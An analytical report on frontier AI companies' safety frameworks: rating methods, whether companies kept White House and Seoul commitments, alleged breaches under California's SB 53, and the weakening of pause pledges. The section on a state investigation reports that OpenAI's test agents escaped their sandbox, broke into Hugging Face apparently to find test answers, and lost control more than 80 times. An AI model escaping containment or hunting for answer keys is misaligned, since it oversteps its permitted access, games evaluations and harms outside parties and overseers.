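To calculate the ceiling, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company got on each criterion and applied their usual weights. On board oversight, for example, OpenAI and Naver each got 90 percent for giving a board committee power over risk decisions. Anthropic got 25 percent for that, but 75 percent for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that the company consults on changes to its policy. The two criteria have equal weight, so a company with both a committee like OpenAI's and a trust like Anthropic's would score 83 percent. The highest score any company actually got was Anthropic's 50 percent.

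A company could reach the overall ceiling of 54 percent, three times the median score, without inventing any new practices. This is good evidence that many companies require less of themselves than they could. It is clearest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Companies can copy risk committees and audit teams from banking or aviation, but most have not. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed may not exist yet.

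On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers, which Stelling and colleagues identify as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Naver also got 90 percent for how often it tests its models, because it promises a new round every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Only Anthropic did better on that criterion, with the one perfect score in the study. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, because it does not expect to reach the point where the promise becomes hard to keep. It would therefore be generous to conclude from these scores that the leaders have something to learn from smaller companies.

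Rating errors probably also make the ceiling a little too high. Raters err in both directions, and the highest of twelve scores tends to be one that was too generous. No one has shown that one company could carry out all the best provisions together, either. The ceiling is still a useful alternative to 100 percent as the top of the scale when turning scores into discounts.

### An earlier rubric

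*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a systematic way to grade these documents before SaferAI did. It set out seven criteria and 21 indicators, with a grade on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga and colleagues wrote it before most of the Seoul signatories had published a framework. The rubric established the approach of breaking a framework into criteria and judging each one, but Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues published in 2025.

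Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wanted graders to judge whether a framework would work. Two of their criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low, and whether it would still do so as circumstances changed. Three more concern whether the company is likely to follow it, including whether the commitments are feasible and whether those responsible have the means to carry them out. The last two are transparency and external scrutiny.

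A grader using the rubric would have to judge whether a threshold is low enough, which SaferAI's raters did not attempt. This brings the grade closer to what most people want to know, but it requires more expertise and probably leads to more disagreement. The rubric's designers proposed surveys, audits or Delphi studies (in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasons and then grade again). Their letter grades also avoid implying that one framework is exactly twice as good as another. But someone has to assign each letter a number before it can be used as a multiplier in a measure of coverage.

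### What a score of 34 percent means

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. It comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which built up their risk management over decades, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose it because regulators, investors and civil society may expect safety frameworks to provide the kind of assurance that risk management provides there, and they wanted to measure how far current frameworks fall short. The standard is not entirely remote, since some of its criteria resemble requirements in the EU's Code of Practice.

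One objection to SaferAI's comparison of frontier AI safety practices with established risk management is that AI developers have less evidence to work from. Airlines can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of past flights, but AI developers have no comparable record of models helping people to build weapons. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it, which supports making the comparison. But the same paper describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. Criteria that depend on missing science lower every company's score, so the companies are not to blame for some of the gap between 34 and 100 percent.

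Whichever standard is right, the scores are more reliable as a rough ordering of frameworks than as a measure of how much risk each would remove. Anthropic's framework clearly commits the company to more than Cohere's does, but the method does not show that it offers four times the protection. Nor does Anthropic's score of 34 percent mean that following its framework would remove 34 percent of the risk. No one has measured how risk changes with the score, and there is little reason to expect the two to change in proportion. A weighted average lets good governance make up for poor security, but in practice a company's risk committee has no control over thieves who have stolen a model's weights.

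The raters also checked whether a commitment was present, but could not check whether it was any good. A company gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and for promising an outside audit even if it then hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. Suppose Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, raised the test score that triggers its safeguards beyond what any of its planned models could reach. The framework would be as precise as before and would probably keep its rating, but it would require almost nothing of Alder for years.

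Detail can earn points in the same way. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74 percent, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI got 0 because it wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards. Its security might be just as good, but an outsider can't tell. Stelling and colleagues respond that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score still means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair way to measure substance, since a company isn't committed to a practice it hasn't documented.

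## Evidence on whether companies keep their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to compare AI companies' promises with what they did. It covers the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured from 2023 onwards, which are older than the Seoul commitments.

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Ten of these sixteen also signed in Seoul. Each company made essentially the same eight commitments:

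1. Have staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them.
6. Report publicly on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests.
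7. Do research on risks to society, and give its safety teams real power.
8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, and educate the public about it.

The White House set out the commitments in three pages, without specifying how much red-teaming or reporting would be enough, and created no way to monitor what companies did. The scope was also uncertain. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model. This is a sensible simplification, but a July signatory with a weaker flagship could object that the commitments never applied to it.

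### Thirty indicators and 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgements.

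The researchers used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand and also ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, then read the pages it found.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Slightly more than half of the final scores are passes, and two people giving passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the observed agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team settled the other 117 cases, about seven per company, by discussion and published a justification for every score.

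All 30 indicators count equally. Public reporting has seven and rewards for outsiders have two, so reporting affects a company's total score more than three times as much. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53 to 49 percent.

### Results at the end of 2024

The average company passed 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed more than fifteen months before it.

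The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues gave points on two information-sharing indicators largely for belonging to the Forum. Leaving out both indicators narrows the gap only from 34 to 30 points. The members are also the companies with the most prominent models and the most to publish about them.

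The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored high for things it would have done without signing. The study has no earlier measurement, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

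Companies did best on the commitments that suited their commercial interests. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority. No company received a passing mark for helping citizens understand the technology.

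The results are almost two years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations of models since their flagships were o1 and Claude 3.5. In an earlier, less detailed review in 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting. More recent evidence on conduct, such as the Future of Life Institute's, covers different questions, so it does not update the 53 percent figure.

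### Missing evidence counts as failure

A company fails an indicator if the researchers found no document proving that it passed. But only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them if it disclosed nothing.

Some companies failed indicators despite publishing evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because its documents did not show that the exercises covered the kinds of risk named in the commitments. Adobe lost the same point for the same reason. Anthropic failed the indicator on model weights because it described controls on access to its systems, but not specifically to the weights. These scores are defensible readings of the documents, but they do not show that the companies broke their commitments.

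The problem is worst in security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company passed each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The 53 percent is best understood as the share of the indicators that companies had publicly shown they met, which does not mean that they broke 47 percent of their promises. Publicly demonstrated observance has some appeal as a measure of coverage, because outsiders cannot rely on a practice they cannot see. But it overlaps with the ratings of substance. Among the eight companies scored in both this study and SaferAI's, Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in each, and Nvidia and Cohere are the bottom two. Better companies may do well on everything, but both methods also reward companies for publishing a lot.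 Multiplying the two scores could therefore penalise a company twice for not publishing the same document.

### Automatic passes

Eight of the sixteen companies had no models that produce audio or images, so the commitment to mark such content did not apply to them. The researchers gave each of them all four points anyway. This raised the average on watermarking to 92 percent, the highest for any commitment. The eight companies with such models still averaged about 84 percent, and only Apple scored zero.

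An automatic pass also explains why the study reports two averages for model-weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section. Three indicators for each of sixteen companies make 48 possible points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight, or 17 percent. The detailed scores also give Palantir all three points, on the ground that it is not a frontier developer and has no such weights to protect, which raises the total to 11, or 22.9 percent.

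The study is inconsistent about this, since its introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero. The better of the two published figures is 17 percent, because Palantir did nothing to earn its points. Leaving Palantir out of the calculation would be better still, and gives eight points out of 45, or 18 percent.

The table corrects the overall scores in the same way. Both the points earned and the points available exclude the watermarking indicators for the eight companies without relevant models and the security indicators for Palantir.

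| Company | Score with automatic passes | Automatic passes removed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 0 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 4 | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 0 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 0 | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| IBM | 53% | 4 | 46% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 4 | 42% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 4 | 42% |
| Palantir | 47% | 7 | 30% |
| Cohere | 43% | 4 | 35% |
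| Scale AI | 40% | 4 | 31% |
| Adobe | 37% | 0 | 37% |
| Inflection | 37% | 4 | 27% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 0 | 37% |
| Apple | 13% | 0 | 13% |
| Average | 53% | | 49% |

The scores in the second column come from the study's indicator tables. Its text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37 percent each, but the published average of 53.3 percent matches the tables. Amazon passed the audio indicator because its Nova models produced no audio. Without that point, its score would be about one percentage point lower.

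The correction barely changes the leaders' scores, but it lowers Inflection's by ten points and Palantir's by seventeen. An automatic pass raises a company's score most when the company has done little else, so it hides the weakest records. Some of the remaining zeros may be too low. Wang and colleagues note that several signatories mostly do not develop models and that the weight-security commitment made little sense for them, yet only Palantir's score benefited from this.

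### Credit despite contrary conduct

The researchers gave a point for any adequate step towards a commitment, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. The pass does not show that Meta's messaging services also use end-to-end encryption, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation but benefits privacy, another of the 30 indicators.

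This rule made scoring more consistent, since weighing a company's good conduct against its bad would have taken much more judgement. But it also prevents the study from recording breaches. A company that published thorough safety tests and then released a model that its own rules prohibited would keep every point. OpenAI even earned its point for advancing safety research by making a promise, its Preparedness Framework, rather than by keeping one.

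### Late safety reports in 2025

Evidence of breaches comes mostly from people who compare companies' documents with their product releases. The simplest cases concern model cards missing at release, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date its card was published.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its new models, including the results of safety tests. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the model card until 16 April. Google said the early release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK government's institute, had examined its models. The tests may well have been thorough, but the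 public could use the model, experimental or not, for three weeks before being able to read about them.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no model card and published one on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not release the results at the time. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so only its Seoul promise to report publicly on implementation applied. That promise sets no deadline for individual models, which makes the breach less clear than Google's even though the delay was twice as long.

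### Disputed breaches of company frameworks

Once a company has a safety framework, critics can check its releases against its own rules. The Midas Project does this more systematically than most. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases, and the evidence for them varies in strength. The group concentrates on the major developers, so a lack of allegations against Naver or G42 is not evidence that they have complied.

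xAI's published framework of August 2025 set a limit of 50 percent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a published score of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher responds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it works as an agent, which is how people often use coding models. xAI could also cite its "may utilize" wording to deny that it broke a commitment, but it would then be conceding that the limit had never bound it.

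The allegation against Google requires more inference. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons at greater length. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a fresh risk evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests, which confirmed that Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model, which is plausible but unproven. If Google's second reply is accurate, the company did run tests but had not published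 them.

### Allegations under California's law

Within weeks of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) taking effect, OpenAI faced the first prominent allegation that a company had violated the law by breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

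Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

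An outsider scoring whether OpenAI kept the commitment would have to choose between these readings, and no independent body can settle the question before a release. If the clause had been clearer, anyone could have judged whether OpenAI had complied. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the case.

A second allegation, made in September 2026, depends less on interpretation. That May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

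OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match particular legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. It did not list them in its reply, although one sentence would have been enough to settle the question.

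Both allegations concern OpenAI, which scored highest in the White House study. These findings may be consistent, because OpenAI publishes more than most companies, which earns it points in the study and also gives critics more promises to check. A count of alleged breaches would therefore be a poor measure of observance, since the company with the vaguest framework and the fewest documents could have the lowest count.

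### What a state investigation found

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in that environment's only link to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

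California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its tests closely, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. Officials also accuse the company of answering subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

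OpenAI disputes this account. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, told Boone for *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the state had singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, anyone relying on the company's own publications knew of about a third of the incidents at most. Not every loss of control breaks a commitment, but an outside rater would want to examine the undisclosed ones. The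 White House study assumed the worst where a company published nothing, but counting only published failures creates the opposite bias, because a company that publishes nothing about its failures appears to have had none.

The state sued under a law against unfair business practices, which covers misleading statements, and under the law of public nuisance, rather than under SB 53. If a company tells customers that it follows a voluntary safety policy and does not, a court might penalise it for misleading them even where no AI law makes the policy binding. The state is seeking a penalty of only $2,500 for each violation, but it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

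### What audits could verify

Watchdogs see only what companies publish, and investigators usually start after something has gone wrong. An audit can examine internal records before anyone makes an allegation.

Some companies have promised outside checks themselves. The outside review in Anthropic's 2025 policy could establish whether required tests took place on time and whether the right people approved a release. Both matter, and companies do make procedural mistakes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. But a procedural review would not show whether the tests were any good. G42's promised external audit might go further, depending on the auditor's instructions, though G42's high score from SaferAI is not evidence that an audit has happened.

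When a company pays for an audit of its commitments, the audit belongs to the company, and outsiders learn the result only if the company releases it. A useful report would name the auditor, list the commitments examined and describe any that the company had not kept. If the company announced only that the audit went well, outsiders would have little more than the company's own assurance.

Birch could pass an audit every year because its framework is nearly empty. Gallagher has a similar worry about Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. She calls the legal document vague and expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework, so for both companies, evidence that they follow the document written for the law does not show that they follow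 the one written for Seoul.

### Incident reports and penalties

Under SB 53, large developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A report can show that something went wrong, but not necessarily that the company broke its framework. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running in July. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The reports go to the state, not the public, so an outside rater could not use them directly.

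Several people involved want a broader duty. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which lobbied against the law a year earlier, has asked California to extend it (Fortune, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, argues that the state must get enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models. It describes the law as a way to trust companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, though that verification is still underdeveloped.

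Penalties would provide stronger evidence. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the publication, reporting or framework requirements. Gallagher doubts that this deters companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For measuring observance, though, the process matters more than the size of the fine, because the state can demand internal documents, the company can contest the allegations, and a judgment would normally be public. But prosecutors choose their cases, so a company without a penalty may have complied or may never have attracted their attention.

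New York's RAISE Act will require faster reports, within 72 hours of a safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Having a second state with its own enforcers makes action against a breach more likely, and the short deadline gives a company less time to settle on a favourable account. But the reports will help outside raters only if the state or the company releases them.

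AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a third in Illinois, which could do the most to fill the gap. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits would produce evidence even about companies that nobody has accused of anything, and repeated audits could show whether a company was improving. How useful they are for a coverage measure will depend on how much of the findings becomes public. The audits will also leave out smaller signatories such as Magic, so a rater would still have to rely on what those companies chose to publish.

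## Commitments that companies later weaken or make conditional

An audit compares a company's conduct with the framework in force, so a company that has weakened its framework since signing can still pass. Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model until an outside team has tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. If the company deletes that rule on Monday and releases an untested model on Tuesday, it has not broken its framework. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach, as long as they explain the change publicly.

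A fresh rating of Alder's framework should register the deletion, but ratings lag behind revisions, as SaferAI's 34 percent for Anthropic already does.

### Promises to pause, old and new

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The October 2024 revision still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

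Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix still includes a promise to delay development, but it applies only in certain situations involving competitors. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which commits it to considering a pause but not to pausing.

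Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons when it announced the new version. The danger thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

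Anthropic's old promise to pause was less firm than it sounds, because the company had left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined. It could have kept the promise and later defined those safeguards so leniently that it would never have to pause. Anthropic says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Weakening the promise openly is better than doing so covertly, and easier for a rater to detect, but the company still promises less than before.

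OpenAI's change is smaller. Its first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", barred further development of any model that still rated "critical", the top tier, after safeguards. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also halts development at the top tier until safeguards meet a set standard. It is weaker mainly because a new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, also notes that the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

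In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them. That same month, Meta committed in its framework to stop developing a model that reached the critical tier. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

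In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing conditions about competitors. Its reviewers said that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The wording of Anthropic's commitments supports the institute's description. For OpenAI, "weakened" is fair but "voided" would be too strong. In its main recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Meta, to restore their pause commitments.

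The same revisions also extended Google DeepMind's framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models that the company uses only internally, and added detail to Meta's account of how it identifies risks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking despite its weaker pledge. A company's overall grade can therefore improve even when it removes the most demanding promise from its framework.

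### Smaller provisions lost between versions

Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI dropped its early workstream on unknown categories of risk. OpenAI scored 0 on that criterion. Half marks for keeping the workstream would have added 2.5 points to its total of 33 and put it ahead of Anthropic. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) also objected that OpenAI's 2025 update made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

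Anthropic publishes a changelog, so its weakened commitments are easier to trace. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, and replaced a fixed safety buffer in its tests with a general requirement to estimate how much models might improve. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 for the first time that month.

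Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are convincing. The three-month schedule, for example, had led teams to repeat tests when they could have been improving them. But someone reading only the current version would not know these provisions had existed.

xAI's revision is harder to defend. Its draft framework contained thresholds that Grok 4 went on to exceed, and the final version, dated six weeks after the model's release, left them out. A draft does not bind a company, so xAI broke no commitment by dropping them. Still, if a company removes a threshold after one of its models has crossed it, outsiders have less reason to trust the thresholds that remain.

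### How clauses about competitors work

Anthropic's appendix describes two situations in which the company will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic is ahead, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
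- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If even one competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, neither situation applies, and Anthropic has no duty to match its more careful competitors. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

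This may already matter, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic probably cannot show that it has a clear lead. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

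Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, the requirements apply by default, and OpenAI can loosen them in response to a rival's conduct. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

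For example, two rival companies, Alder and Cedar, might each promise to delay a dangerous model if they have strong evidence that the other is delaying too.

| Alder delays | Cedar delays | What the clauses require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each must keep delaying while it can verify the other's delay |
| Yes | No | Cedar must delay once it has evidence of Alder's delay; Alder may stop |
| No | Yes | Alder must delay once it has evidence of Cedar's delay; Cedar may stop |
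| No | No | Nothing |

In the bottom row, both companies race ahead without breaking their word, so a rater scoring observance would have to give both full marks. They could stay there indefinitely, even if both would prefer the top row, because neither has promised to go first. The top row is also fragile, because if Cedar keeps its delay secret for commercial reasons, Alder has no evidence of it and no duty to continue.

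Adding Anthropic's clause about being in the lead helps when one company is well ahead, but not in a close race, when both companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. A short unconditional commitment would help more. If each company promised to delay for three months whatever the other did, and to extend the delay only if the other had also delayed, both would start in the top row with time to gather evidence.

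If both companies had a clause like OpenAI's and safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, neither could relax its safeguards until someone else released a dangerous system with weaker ones. But a third developer with no such clause could release a system with safeguards worth 3. Alder and Cedar could then each drop to 4 if they judged that this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Each would be assessing its own decision, and could reason that the third developer had already caused most of the increase in risk.

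### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic defends its clauses as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

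According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and that shared rules would let each lab know what its rivals had to do.

Conditional promises can also give rivals a reason to cooperate. Cedar gains by racing ahead if Alder will delay no matter what, but if Alder will delay only when Cedar does, Cedar can get Alder to delay by delaying too. This works only if Cedar can prove that it is holding back and Alder has committed in advance to respond, so a clause that says a company "may" respond achieves much less.

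Conditional commitments are weak in practice because each company can wait for another to act first. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each proposal depended on many companies in several countries stopping together, under terms that nobody had defined. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments by revising them, and asks why any other company should promise what Anthropic would not.

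In a measure of coverage, a conditional commitment should count for less than a firm one, even when there is a good reason for the condition. If a company would have to pause only when its competitors behave well, the discount should reflect how likely they are to do so. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold has no exception for competition. Because each company sets its own thresholds, a clause about rivals does not necessarily breach that promise, but a company that used one to proceed above its own threshold would struggle to explain how it had kept the promise.

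### Which version to score against

A rater can compare a revised commitment with the text it replaced, the text at signing, or the strongest text so far. For Anthropic's version 3, the result can depend on this choice.

When Anthropic signed in Seoul in May 2024, its policy was still in its first version, which contained the general promise to pause but no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic added that threshold in October 2024 and kept both it and the unconditional promise until February 2026. A pause on either ground now depends on competitors.

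Let c be the chance that the conditions about competitors hold when Anthropic would otherwise have had to pause. No one has measured c, but it is probably low because the race is close. The table uses an illustrative value of 20 percent and counts an unconditional promise as 100 percent.

| Reference version | Kept of the general promise to pause | Kept of the promise to pause over AI-driven research |
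|---|---|---|
| Text in force (version 3.4) | 100% | 100% |
| Text at signing (version 1.0) | 20% | Nothing lost, since there was no such threshold |
| Strongest text so far (version 2.2) | 20% | 20% |

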